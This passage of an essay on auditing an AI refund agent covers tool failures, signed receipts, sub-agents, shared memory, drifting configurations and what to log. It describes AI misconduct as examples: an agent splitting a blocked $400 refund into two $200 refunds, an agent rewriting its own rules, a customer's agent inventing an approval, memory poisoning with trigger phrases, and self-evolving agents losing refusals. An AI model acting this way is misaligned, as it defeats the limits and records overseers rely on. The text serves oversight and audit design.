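An auditor who finds a wrong date in a tool's output also has to decide whether the agent should have noticed. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called ToolMaze to measure how well models notice tool faults. It has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks. Each task runs once normally and once with each of four faults, for a total of 2,000 cases. A fault is either explicit, such as an error code, or implicit, where the output has the right format but the wrong content. It is also either transient, so that a second call would work, or permanent.

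The researchers counted an agent as having recovered if it retried a transient fault, found another route around a permanent one, or stopped when no route existed. These are the average recovery rates of nine models whose prompt warned them that tools might fail:

| | Explicit error | Plausible but wrong output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient fault | 81.4% | 27.7% | 53.75 points |
| Permanent fault | 38.1% | 17.6% | 20.54 points |

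The average difference is about 37 points. Recovery from permanent explicit errors was already poor, so it had less room to fall. The smaller difference for permanent faults therefore does not mean that the models were better at noticing them.

The warning helped some models considerably. With a transient wrong output, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 5.75% of tasks without the warning and 27.75% with it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 6.75% to 43.25%. Both completed more than 70% of tasks when nothing went wrong and the prompt had no warning. The reference agent therefore includes any warning about unreliable tools in the shop's instructions. An auditor who tests a copy without that warning may conclude that no agent could have caught the error.

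Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 17.85 points in ordinary task success but only 4.88 points in recovery.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found a flaw in ToolMaze's test harness. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the context, so the model could assume the others had run too. The paper corrected this for its own experiments, but it is unclear how much the flaw affected ToolMaze's original figures. An auditor could find the same fault in a real harness, where the context would contain a lookup that never happened.

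Harnesses can also check outputs on the model's behalf. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested this with four models from DeepSeek and Qwen on 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with wrong but plausible outputs. The monitor adds a note to the tool's result that names the property the result violates and the tools that could help. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that success rose from 10.9% to 28.1%, so most tasks still failed. The note comes from the operator's code, so a log that stores it and the tool's result as one text would attribute the operator's words to the tool's supplier.

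The wrong delivery date might be harder to catch than many of these faults. Zhu and colleagues give a negative stock count as an example of an implicit failure, and a simple check would reject that. But 20 April is a plausible date, so the agent would have needed another source, such as the courier's record, to discover the error.

### Facts that replay cannot check

Replay cannot check whether the order tool's date is true, just as PeerReview's witnesses could not check the weather station's report. If an auditor feeds "delivered 20 April" into a copy of the shop's agent, the copy also pays the refund and the replay matches. The match shows only that the agent handled the date as agreed.

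Haeberlen and colleagues suggest a partial way around this, using the example of a shared storage system whose members declare how much space they will contribute. A member who contributes nothing breaks no rule if the protocol accepts zero, but if the protocol sets a minimum, the system can detect anyone who stores less. The shop could similarly require its agent to compare the order tool's date with the courier's before any refund above $200. The courier may also be wrong, but replay could then reveal whether the agent skipped the required comparison.

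Before asking whether the date is correct, the auditor needs to know that the order tool really returned 20 April. PeerReview solves this by making each side, here the supplier's order service and the shop, sign what it sends and receives.

1. The service adds an entry to its own log, say number 40, with the type SEND and the content "to the shop: delivered 20 April". It computes the entry's fingerprint h₄₀ from the previous fingerprint h₃₉ and the new entry, as in any hash-chained log.
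2. It sends the shop the reply, the number 40, the fingerprint h₃₉ and its signature on the pair (40, h₄₀).
3. The shop now has everything it needs to compute h₄₀ for itself. It checks the signature and discards the reply if the signature is invalid.
4. The shop adds an entry to its own log, say number 71, with the type RECV, which holds the reply, the sender's name and the sender's entry number. It keeps the service's signature with the entry.
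5. It returns an acknowledgement with the number 71, the fingerprint h₇₀ and its signature on (71, h₇₁).
6. The service computes h₇₁, checks the signature and keeps it.

The shop cannot invent a reply, because an entry for a received message counts only with the sender's signature. The supplier cannot deny having sent "20 April", because the shop holds the supplier's signature on a fingerprint that covers those exact words. The shop cannot deny having received the reply, because the supplier holds the shop's signed acknowledgement.

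If no acknowledgement arrives, the service sends the reply to the shop's witnesses, who forward it. The shop can still accept the reply late, but it remains under suspicion until it responds. PeerReview distinguishes suspicion from proof because a slow network can look like a refusal to answer.

A dishonest supplier might keep two logs, one with 20 April for the shop and one with 30 March for everybody else. To prevent this, everyone who receives a signed fingerprint passes it to the signer's witnesses, who ask for the log entries that connect the fingerprints. The supplier could not produce those entries, because a single chain cannot contain both versions of entry 40.

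### When the tool does not sign

Suppose the order service returns an unsigned reply, and the shop's log contains "delivered 20 April". The service may have returned that date, the harness may have misread the reply and taken the date from another order, or somebody at the shop may have written the line to justify a refund to a friend. If the shop gave an outsider a fingerprint of its log on 14 May, it cannot change the line afterwards without detection, but the fingerprint does not show whether the line was true when it was written.

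An operator who can invent logged tool outputs weakens every later check. Replay takes the logged outputs as given, so the operator can make almost any action look correct. The operator could also call the tool several times and log only the convenient answer.

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 produce signed receipts for tool calls, but they differ in who holds the signing key. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's runtime, which is part of the harness, makes the call and signs a receipt containing the tool's name, hashes of the arguments and output, and the time. The model has no access to the key, so it cannot forge a receipt for a call that never happened. But the operator runs the runtime, so it could sign anything. The same secret key both signs and checks receipts, so an auditor who can check a receipt could also forge one.

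*Epistemic Guard* moves signing into a separate proxy, and anyone can check its signatures with a public key. The proxy has no function for signing the model's prose or untrusted tool text. Keeping signing separate from the agent protects the records better if the agent misbehaves, but a customer still has to trust the shop if the shop runs the proxy.

Model companies also sign some material. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs its models' reasoning, and Google signs reasoning and requests to use tools. These signatures let each company's service check that the material is unchanged when a harness sends it back. Outsiders cannot verify the signatures, which do not cover the tool's reply.

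In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) gives the signing key to the service that receives the call, as PeerReview would. In his protocol, Sello, the service signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the reply, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public append-only log. The owner later collects the receipts and checks them against what the agent reported. A receipt is 467 bytes, and creating one adds about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, excluding the time to send it to the log. Because the receipt holds only a hash of the reply, the shop also has to keep the reply.

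Sello covers only half of PeerReview's exchange. The agent presents a token authorising it to use the service but does not sign each message, so a dishonest service could issue a receipt for a call that never took place. Figuera acknowledges that a service could collude with the operator or reissue an old event as a new one. He also warns that a log could return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. Since the receipts are encrypted for the owner, a customer in a dispute with the shop would depend on the shop to disclose them.

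The main obstacle is that services have to take part. In May 2026, Figuera reported that Sello had no adoption and noted that services have no reason of their own to issue receipts. His survey also describes Signet, a project in which an MCP server can sign its responses, although his comparison table lists Signet as lacking signing by the receiving service.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a method that relies on a notary rather than on the tool's cooperation. The shop and the notary set up the encrypted connection to the order service together, so that neither can complete it alone and the notary cannot read the content. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript, and the shop can later reveal the relevant part. This proves that a particular server sent the reply, provided that the notary did not collude with the shop.

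| Who signs | What the signature prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | The operator logs an output that the tool never gave |
| The operator's harness or proxy | The model invents a tool call | The operator signs a false output |
| A notary on the connection | The operator invents a server's reply | The notary and the operator collude, or the operator leaves out some calls |
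| The service | The operator invents or alters a reply | The service signs a call that never happened, or receipts go missing |
| Both sides, with witnesses | Either side invents or denies a message | Both sides collude, or the signed content is untrue |

If a supplier signs the message "delivered 20 April", it can't later deny to the shop that it sent the message, but the date is as doubtful as before.

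### Sub-agents and delegated work

The shop's agent might pass part of its work to sub-agents, which are other agents that it calls. Each usually has its own context and instructions. Suppose one sub-agent checks whether orders qualify for a refund. The main agent sends it an order, and it replies "eligible".

The sub-agent's reply is input to the main agent, because it comes from outside the main agent's context, but to the customer or an outside auditor it is an act of the shop. The shop chose the sub-agent's model, wrote its instructions and can save both, so the reference agent has to include them. Otherwise, an operator could classify its own errors as outside inputs by splitting one agent into two.

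Inside the shop, distinguishing the main agent from the sub-agent still helps to find the mistake. If the main agent left out the delivery date when it passed on the task, the error is in the delegation. If it sent the date and the sub-agent misread it, the error is in the sub-agent. If the sub-agent replied "not eligible" and the refund went out anyway, the main agent ignored the result. An auditor needs the exact task and the exact reply to tell these cases apart. Shah and Kathrotia also want the log to record which permissions the main agent passed on, so that an auditor can check that the sub-agent never received more than the main agent had. They cite tests in which faults spread further as chains gained more agents, and blind retries repeated the original error.

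The list of available sub-agents is configuration, but the main agent may decide during a run which of them to call. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend documenting both the planned arrangement of agents and the one that arose during the run. They also recommend recording the identity used for each tool call. If a sub-agent pays a refund with a manager's credentials, the payment company's records will show the manager, who may never have seen the order. Kraishan describes the same effect in MCP servers that pass a caller's credentials on to another service, whose records then attribute the action to the caller.

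Delegation can also cause one approval to be used more than once. Suppose a manager approves one refund of $400, and the main agent hands the payment to a sub-agent, which is slow to answer. The main agent tries again with a second sub-agent, and both pay. Each payment may carry a fresh single-use token, so neither looks like a repeat, and an auditor who looked at either one alone would find nothing wrong. Shah and Kathrotia report that to prevent this, the issuer of the approval had to count how often agents used it and keep that count outside any agent's context.

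Shah and Kathrotia also mention a theoretical analysis of teams of people and agents. In that analysis, no rule for dividing responsibility could meet four basic requirements at once when the team was autonomous enough and its members influenced one another in a loop. The refund is an easier case because the task, the reply and the payment happen in sequence and the shop runs every agent involved.

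### Stores that several agents share

Several agents may read and write one memory store. If the shop runs them all, the store is part of the shop's state but not the state of any single agent, and the shop is responsible for its contents. To rebuild the store from a snapshot, the auditor needs every agent's writes in the order the store received them.

The order of reads also matters. Suppose two of the shop's agents, one for email and one for chat, handle the same complaint. Both check the store at 10:00 and find no refund for the order. At 10:01 each pays $400 and adds a note. Each agent did what the reference agent would have done with what it read, so replaying them separately would show that both match the reference. The mistake is in the design, which lets two agents act on the same record without reserving it first. Pustozerova and colleagues describe incidents like this, in which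 every component works as expected and the failure arises from their interaction. They also warn that the clocks of different components may disagree, so timestamps alone may not establish which agent read first.

If different operators share a store, an entry written by another operator's agent is input. For example, a courier's agent might write "customer reports damage" in a record that a shop's agent reads. The shop needs the author's signature on each entry for the same reason that it needs a signature on a tool's reply. Shah and Kathrotia cite an attack in which someone with access to a shared store adds entries that agents retrieve only when a user's message contains a certain phrase. The agents otherwise perform normally, so routine tests would probably miss the entries.

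| Other agent | For the agent that reads its output | For an outside party | Who answers for a false output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent under the same operator | Input | The operator's own act | The operator |
| Counterpart under another operator | Input | The other operator's act | The other operator, while the reader's operator answers for relying on it |
| Several writers to one shared store | State that others can change | The act of whoever wrote the entry | The writer's operator, if the entry identifies the writer |

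### Accomplices and the false approval

An agent can also pass on another's fault or help to hide it. Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate this with three nodes in their storage protocol. Node C breaks the rules by requesting more units from node B before releasing those it already holds. B can detect the violation, but node A receives only a correct grant from B. If B does not report the violation, A has no evidence against C, and B becomes what they call a faulty accomplice.

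When a node breaks the protocol in a way that eventually affects a correct node, PeerReview guarantees that some faulty node involved will be exposed or remain under suspicion. It does not guarantee that C will be exposed in such a case. To clear itself, B has to hand over C's signed message.

Companies that pass information along can use the same principle to assign blame. Suppose the order system got its delivery date from the courier. The shop holds a message signed by the supplier that gives the date as 20 April, so the supplier has to answer for the date unless it can produce the courier's signed message with the same date. A supplier that didn't keep that message may still be innocent, but nobody else can trace the error past the supplier. An operator therefore has a reason to keep signed copies of whatever its agent repeats.

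The claim of approval on 14 May came from the customer's agent. Unlike a weather report or a delivery date, it concerns a message that the shop itself supposedly sent. If both sides had followed PeerReview's exchange, the customer's agent would hold the shop's signature on the approval and could attach the signed message to its claim. The harness could then check the message without asking the model to judge who was telling the truth.

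If the customer's side produces a valid signature, the approval was real, and any fault lies with the shop for not keeping a record of it. Otherwise, the shop is entitled to treat the claim as unsupported. The customer's agent may have invented the approval, or the customer may have told it to make the claim. An auditor could tell which happened by checking that agent's log for an approval among its inputs. The customer's side is responsible to the shop either way, though the customer may have a complaint against whoever supplied the agent.

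Whether the shop's agent deviated still depends on its instructions. If they allowed late refunds only with an approval in the shop's own records, then paying the refund was a deviation, even if the lie was convincing.

The shop's agent may also have repeated the claim, telling the payment company that a manager had approved the refund so that it would release the money. That message would be the shop's own act, even though the claim came from the customer's agent. The shop could produce the signed message it received to show that it did not invent the approval, but it would still have to explain why its agent presented a customer's claim as the shop's own decision.

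## When the reference agent changes over time

A note in memory need not change the agent the shop agreed to run, because the note is part of the state s that the fixed policy π_c(a | s, x) receives as input.

Behaviour can still change a great deal when the reference agent stays fixed. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 105 scenarios where the agent's memory held preferences that didn't apply to the task, such as impatience or a wish to save money. These preferences worsened the values the models passed to their tools at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code when its memory was empty. It refused 54.4% after three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, from which it saved strategies for later use, though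 its weights had not changed.

An auditor who uses π_c would find that the coding agent behaved as agreed both times, given its memory. But anyone who approved the agent after testing it with an empty memory knew only π_c(a | empty, x). The parties therefore need to say which states their tests covered.

The same method could account for any change. If the operator keeps training the weights, the auditor can treat the training code as c and the weights as part of s. The instructions can go into s too. Eventually c is only a program that runs whatever it is given, so every action matches it. A fixed policy works as a reference only if the parties agree on which items may count as state.

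### Five sources of change

| Change | Who makes it | Whether the log can show it | Reference afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| History goes missing | The harness, the operator's retention settings or a fault | It can show a gap, but not the missing content | The same configuration, with an uncertain state |
| Instructions change | The operator's staff | Yes, if it keeps every version | The new version, if authorised, from the date it takes effect |
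| The agent rewrites its instructions, skills or tools | The agent, with access the operator gave it | Yes, if every such write passes through it | The new version, if the previous one allowed the change |
| A different model runs under the same name | The provider | Not from the name | The agreed model, even if nobody can run it any more |
| Training changes the weights | The operator's training code, using the agent's experience | Yes, if the operator saves each set of weights | The last approved set of weights |

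Missing history matters most when the auditor lacks it. If the harness dropped old entries before the agent acted, the agent had a smaller state, which the auditor can load from a saved copy. Without a copy, the auditor doesn't know which state s to use. If the missing entries might have included the note about exceptions, the auditor can't tell whether the refund was to be expected.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes comparing an agent's memory with a trusted ledger and measuring drift as the distance between their embeddings. This could detect a memory that has moved far from its sources, but it might miss the loss of a short phrase such as "the customer says", which would probably change the embedding very little.

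When an agent rewrites part of itself, the log can record exactly what changed without showing the effects. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, an optimiser revised a one-step programming workflow over 20 rounds, and the researchers kept the version that did best on programming tests. The new workflow made three independent attempts and chose among them. Although that change looks harmless, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step favoured detailed answers, including detailed harmful ones.

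They also gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks, in which an agent might write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of cases ended unsafely. Sometimes the tool had a security flaw, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the checks the second job needed. A new tool's first successful use is therefore weak evidence that later uses will be safe.

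The shop's log would look the same if the provider replaced the model but kept its name. Some model names include a date, such as claude-haiku-4-5-20251001, but the operator still has to trust the provider not to change the model behind the name. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) used an OpenAI embedding model with no dated version and planned to archive the raw vectors so that others could recompute the results. If the shop's retriever relied on such a model, an unannounced update could change which passages the agent saw.

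The operator can test for such a change by sending the model the same prompts at intervals, as Chen and colleagues did with tools. Because the model samples its answers, small changes take many runs to detect. Suppose the chance of an improper refund on one test prompt rises from 2% to 5%. In 50 runs, the operator should expect one refund before the change and two or three after it, which could easily be chance. In 500 runs, it should expect about 10 before and 25 after, a difference less likely to be chance. If the shop promised a particular dated model, that model remains the reference, and stored answers may be the only evidence of how it behaved. If the shop promised only "the current model", the customer has been promised very little, because the agreement allows the provider's updates.

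Training an agent on its own experience can change it gradually. *Your Agent May Misevolve* tested a method in which a model invents programming tasks, solves them and trains on the results. The researchers ran it for 200 steps on two small models and measured safety every ten steps. Safety declined steadily, unlike in the refund experiment, where a single rewarded refund seemed to cause the change. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. Because each set of weights may differ only slightly from the one before, an auditor should compare the current weights with the approved ones.

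Tallam combines several of these differences in a score for how hard a part of an agent is to govern:

g = μ · c · (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the part changes, c is how strongly it affects later behaviour, r is how easily people can reverse a change, and o is how easily they can observe it. (This c is unrelated to the configuration.) Tallam's values, which are illustrative guesses and not measurements, are 0.02 for an agent's written description of itself, 0.61 for its memory and 0.90 for weights that change during use. The self-description changes most often of the three, but people can read and restore it.

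### Judging an action by its date

A reference that changes can still be exact if the parties treat it as a series of dated versions. Every change to the configuration is then an event in the log, which records the new content, who made the change, who authorised it and when it takes effect. Let c(t) be the latest authorised version in effect at time t. The auditor judges an action at that time by

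π_c(t)(a | s_t, x_t)

where s_t and x_t are the state and input at that moment.

Suppose the shop's instructions give customers 30 days to return goods. On 12 May somebody changes this to 60 days, and on 14 May the agent refunds $400 for an order that is 45 days old. The verdict depends on how the edit came about.

| Circumstances of the edit | Limit in force on 14 May | Verdict on the refund |
|---|---|---|
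| The shop authorised it with immediate effect | 60 days | The agent behaved as agreed |
| The shop authorised it but had promised seven days' notice | 30 days | The shop switched to the new text too early |
| An employee made it without authority | 30 days | The shop ran an agent nobody had agreed to |
| Somebody logged it on 15 May with the date 12 May | 30 days | The shop cannot rely on a version it recorded after the refund |

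If the shop instead shortened the limit from 60 days to 30 on 12 May, a conversation that began on 11 May might still have the old text in its context. If the harness never supplied the new text, the harness is at fault. If the context contained both versions and the model followed the old one, the model is at fault. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls this second case state drift, where an agent has the relevant update but acts on an outdated version. State drift can be hard to identify. When a judge model from a different family checked the paper's labels, its agreement with them was only 0.37, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

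The customer's claim can depend on a different date from the agent's action. Somebody who asked for a refund on 11 May, when the limit was 60 days, might have a good claim against the shop even if the agent correctly applied the new limit on 14 May. An auditor has to treat what the shop owes the customer and whether the agent deviated as separate questions.

Restoring an old version of the instructions may not restore the old behaviour. Tallam tested this with GPT-4.1-mini by changing its self-description from careful to brief and decisive, letting it build up memories of users who rewarded speed, and then restoring the original description. For decisiveness, a judge model gave average scores of 2.0 before the change, 7.0 after it and 5.4 once the old text was back. The share of the change that remained was

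(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The test covered only five tasks and one family of models. Tallam then ran a larger pilot with two models from different providers, ten tasks and no judge. By one measure of difference in meaning, 78% and 80% of the change remained. But any addition to the context might shift the answers. The pilot had no condition that both restored the text and cleared the memory, so it could not show how much of the effect came from the memories.

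The same could happen at the shop if somebody restored the 30-day limit on 13 May but the agent kept a note from the day before about generous refunds. The fault would lie in the session that produced the note, or in the shop's decision to restore the instructions without reviewing what the agent had saved in the meantime.

### Rebuilding the agent's state on 14 May

Dated versions are useful only if the auditor can also recover s_t. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system for long-running agents designed with this in mind. It has ten stores, including ones for facts, past cases, tasks and emails. The software adds new entries to the end of each store and, in normal operation, never changes or deletes old ones. It works out the current state by replaying the entries in order.

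Springdrift also keeps its configuration, memory and logs in Git, a system that saves successive versions of files. By default, Springdrift saves a version every five minutes, and an operator can restore the whole directory to any saved version. If the refund happened at 14:32, the 14:30 version lacks the two minutes before it, so the auditor can load the 14:35 version and stop the replay at 14:32.

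Having every entry on disk does not mean that the agent used every entry. When Springdrift starts, a component called the Librarian loads up to 30 days of entries by default, and the agent's memory tools search what the Librarian has loaded. If the agent last started at t₀, its loaded memory at time t comes from

entries dated from t₀ − 30 days to t

Suppose a manager recorded on 10 April that this customer was to have no more exceptions. The Librarian loaded the entry if the agent last started on 9 May, when the entry was 29 days old, but left it out if the agent restarted on the morning of 14 May, when it was 34 days old. In the second case, an auditor who replayed everything on disk would find the manager's instruction and might blame the model for ignoring it, although the model never had access to it. The loading window is therefore part of the configuration, and the auditor also needs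 to know when the agent last started. When the Librarian is not running, the tools read the files directly and could return old entries.

The date on the auditor's own computer can matter too. Springdrift reduces its confidence in a fact as it ages, using

confidence = c₀ · 2^(−age / 30 days)

where c₀ is the confidence at the time of writing. It does this whenever it reads the fact and leaves the stored number alone. A fact saved on 14 April with a confidence of 0.8 has a confidence of 0.4 on 14 May and 0.2 on 13 June. An auditor who restores the files in June has to set the clock back to 14 May, or the copy will trust the fact less than the agent did.

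Some of Springdrift's safety settings also change as it runs. When a monitoring component detects a pattern of risky outputs, it can multiply the safety checks' thresholds by 0.85. This lowers the default threshold for blocking an output from 0.55 to about 0.47, so the system would block an output with a risk score of 0.50 instead of sending it back for revision. The current thresholds are part of the system's state, although the rule for tightening them is part of its configuration.

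Brady tested the system with one operator for 23 days and reconstructed one 56-second decision, which involved six model calls and five tool calls, from the logs alone. The trial was shorter than the 30-day loading window, so it probably could not show what happens when an instruction becomes too old to load.

### Identifying an agent by its recent behaviour

Some operators can't name every version, particularly when they rent a model, but they could identify the agent by its recent behavior instead. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) includes this method in a proposed identity system. The system measures quantities such as response time and refusal rate over a period, for example the last 30 days, and compares them with the agent's registered description. In the paper's example, an agent that should respond within 200 milliseconds takes 220, which raises an alert.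 The cause might be a different model or a busy server.

They prove that the system detects a replaced model if the replacement moves at least one measured quantity beyond its tolerance. They acknowledge that a replacement escapes detection if it keeps every quantity within tolerance. Detection therefore depends on the choice of quantities and tolerances, and the proof adds little beyond that.

A rolling average also reacts slowly. Suppose the chance that the shop's agent grants a late refund jumps from 2% to 95% on 12 May, and the number of late requests is the same every day. At the end of 13 May, the 30-day rate is

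(28 × 2% + 2 × 95%) / 30 ≈ 8.2%

With a tolerance of ten percentage points, the alert would come at the end of 15 May, a day after the disputed refund. A seven-day window would trigger the alert on 12 May, but with so few requests it would also produce more false alarms. If the shop replaced the registered description every month with the latest figures, the rate could rise by nine points each month without an alert.

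An operator can get faster results by asking the agent a fixed set of questions. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) computes a hash of the agent's answers and counts the positions where it differs from a baseline hash. The hash must give similar values for similar answers, unlike the hashes in PeerReview's log, which change completely if a single word changes. The questions could also affect an agent that remembers them. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents change over long sessions, avoids this by asking its questions in a copy of the session.

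It is unclear how often an operator would need to repeat such tests. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, but the figure comes from a simulation and may be a poor guide to real deployments. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends giving each behavioural profile an expiry date and recording the model version, tools, memory policy and other conditions under which it holds. An operator who did this would need much of the version record that a behavioural test was supposed to replace.

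Recent behaviour is a useful check on a hosted model, and there may be no better one. But it is a poor standard for judging a single refund, because one improper payment among hundreds of correct ones would barely change the average.

### Approving changes in advance

The parties can also agree on a range of permitted changes before the agent starts work. For example, the shop might let its staff set the returns limit between 14 and 60 days, and let the agent save customers' preferences but not approvals. The edit on 12 May would then need no new agreement, although the log would still have to show when it took effect.

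The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements. According to Sysart's online summary, Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system is on the market or in use that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Article 43(4) covers the new assessment that such a modification requires.

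Under *Recital 128*, in the European Commission's online text, changes to how a continuously learning system works and performs should not count as substantial, and so should not require a new assessment, if the provider determined them in advance and the conformity assessment covered them. An agent that learns by adding to its memory might fall under this wording, because the recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". If a supplier replaced a hosted model without warning, it would be much harder to describe the replacement as a change the provider had determined in advance.

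These rules do not apply yet. The original deadline for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services was 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amends the Act to delay them. Another law firm, Barnes & Thornburg, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. An agent that pays refunds for kettles probably isn't high-risk, so the shop can borrow from these rules but probably doesn't have to follow them.

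The permitted range is hard to describe. A range for the text of the instructions is easy to check, but the coding agent that began to accept harmful requests had saved only strategies from ordinary programming, which a list of permitted kinds of notes would probably have allowed. The shop could add a limit on behaviour, such as fewer than one unapproved late refund in 100 test conversations, and repeat the test as the memory grows.

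### Can an agent that edits its own rules deviate?

Suppose the shop lets the agent edit its own instructions. On 12 May the agent changes the returns limit from 30 days to 60, and on 14 May it refunds the 45-day-old order. The refund is correct under the version in force that day. But the agent could justify any payment by changing the rule first, so it seems that it could never deviate.

But the edit is also an action, which the auditor can judge by the version in force just before it. If that version let the agent change its tone but not the returns limit, the edit on 12 May was a deviation and the 60-day text never became part of the reference. The auditor therefore judges the refund by the 30-day limit, and it is a deviation too. Each version is valid only if the one before it allowed the change, and the series starts with a version that people approved.

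The agent must not be able to edit the rule that sets what it may edit. Otherwise it could first give itself permission to change limits and then change one, and each step would be valid under the rules in force at the time. An instruction can't stop the model from editing the rule, so the harness has to block the write. In Springdrift, the operator writes the file that sets out the agent's basic commitments, and nothing can change it while the agent is running.

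Small permitted changes can still add up. If the agent may raise the limit by up to 10% at a time, five edits give

30 × 1.1⁵ ≈ 48 days

After four edits the limit is about 44 days and the agent should refuse the refund, but after the fifth it should pay. Each edit was allowed, but nobody agreed to a 48-day limit. Tallam calls this compositional drift and considers it the main danger with agents that modify themselves. The shop can prevent it by restricting the total change from the original version, for example by never allowing a limit above 35 days.

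Measuring an agent's total change requires keeping its original version. *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation of groups of agents, gives each agent a fixed initial profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, along with a copy that the agent can revise. The model is given both when it considers a revision, and the simulation records the current profile at fixed intervals whether or not the agent has changed it. An auditor with these records could measure the total change since the start as well as the latest change.

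If the original agreement let the agent change anything, including the rule about changes, the objection is correct and no refund could count as a deviation. The customer or payment company could still complain that the shop gave such an agent control of its money, but comparing the agent with its reference could not prove that complaint.

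## What must be logged

An auditor of the 14 May refund can use only what the shop recorded at the time. If that is a one-line entry in the action log, the auditor is unlikely to find out which returns page the model read or which note it retrieved from memory. The shop therefore has to decide what to log before it knows which refund someone will dispute.

### Version numbers and full copies

Configuration, state and input each need a different kind of record.

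| Category | Examples at the shop | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Instructions, tool definitions, retriever settings, harness code, returns page | A hash and version number for each run, and one stored copy of every version |
| State | Memory, conversation so far | A snapshot, and the full text of every write since then with its writer and source |
| Input | Customer's messages, tool outputs, web pages | The full content, its source and the time |

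The log must also include the model's full replies and tool requests, since these are the behavior being audited. For a hosted model, the operator has to record the model's dated name instead of a hash of its weights.

Memory and outside data are the hardest items to place in this table. Pustozerova and colleagues' rule is that a version number is enough if one exists, but the operator should record the full content if it has no version or if the agent can write to it. The record should also include the source of anything the agent retrieved.

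Logging a version identifier instead of the full instructions saves a lot of space. If the shop's instructions are 8 kB long and its agent handles 500 conversations a day, copying them into every log takes 4 MB a day. Using a 32-byte hash as the identifier takes 16 kB a day.

But a version number is useful only if somebody has kept that version. The MCP registry holds no tool definitions, for example, so the shop needs its own copy of every version it uses, and a hash to show that each copy is the right one.

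Version numbers work less well for memory that the agent writes. A version number would help an auditor only if the harness had also saved that version of the memory or every write leading up to it. The auditor couldn't reliably recover missing writes by rerunning the model, because its output is sampled and could differ. The same applies to any document the agent can edit. If the shop let its agent correct mistakes on the help pages, it would have to start logging the agent's edits in full.

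Pustozerova and colleagues also want operators to save the whole context, because text that an attacker has manipulated may exist only during the run. To save space, the harness can store each piece of the context once and record which pieces went into each call. Every call sends the conversation again, so an agent that makes 40 calls and adds 2 kB each time sends 2 + 4 + … + 80 = 1,640 kB in total, of which only 80 kB is new.

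Some of their other recommendations concern what the agent was free to do. The log needs both the intended and the actual settings, because the shop's design may require staff to approve refunds above $200, but somebody may have switched the approval step off on 14 May. For an agent that operates a web page, the log should show that the agent clicked the button marked "approve", because a click recorded only as a position on the screen is hard to interpret.

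The list is based on expert judgement, and nobody has yet tested whether auditors reach better conclusions with these records. The paper's 23 contributors commented on their own fields and did not necessarily endorse the whole paper.

### Fields that a rule depends on

Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval before any late refund, and its log contains every tool call but no approvals. An auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rule. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record, and they prove the fairly obvious point that logging more events of the same kind doesn't help. The shop should therefore list the fields needed to check each of its rules.

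Existing logs often lack these fields. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran an automatic rule checker on recorded agent sessions. The logs rarely included approvals and never timestamps. General rules caught most attacks, but they also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because the checker couldn't distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones.

A log also needs to record failed attempts. An agent might request a $400 refund, be blocked by the harness, and then request two $200 refunds. If the log keeps only successful calls, the auditor sees two ordinary refunds and no sign that the agent tried to get around the limit. Nian and colleagues also note that when a log contains no approval step, either the run skipped the step or the log failed to record it. The harness could mark the start and end of every stage to distinguish the two, though they treat this as an open problem.

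A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, 64% of which were tools that accept unchecked input from the model. This is only indirect, weak evidence of how far current software falls short on logging, because a project with such flaws could still keep a complete log.

Their evidence on speed is more direct. A program that checks each tool call before it runs and then signs a record of the call added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model call takes between 1 and 30 seconds. They built all the tools in these tests themselves and acknowledge that they haven't done a complete audit of a deployed system.

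They also tested what an auditor can recover without a log. Their method slightly biases each agent's word choices in a pattern that only the holder of a secret key can detect. With the key, an auditor could assign 82% to 87% of the tokens in a joint text to the agent that wrote them. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, agent-level attribution was 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.17% for other methods. The method may help identify which agent wrote a passage, but it can't show whether an action broke a rule.

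### Eight points where content moves

A log of tool calls leaves out most of what can go wrong with memory and compaction. Shah and Kathrotia instead propose logging every transfer of content between four stores: the working context, the session history (the full transcript of a run, kept outside the prompt), persistent memory, and the environment the agent acts on. They identify eight kinds of transfer.

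| Transfer | Example at the shop | Main things to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The order tool returns a delivery date | Source, trust label and hash of each piece, and the call that produced it |
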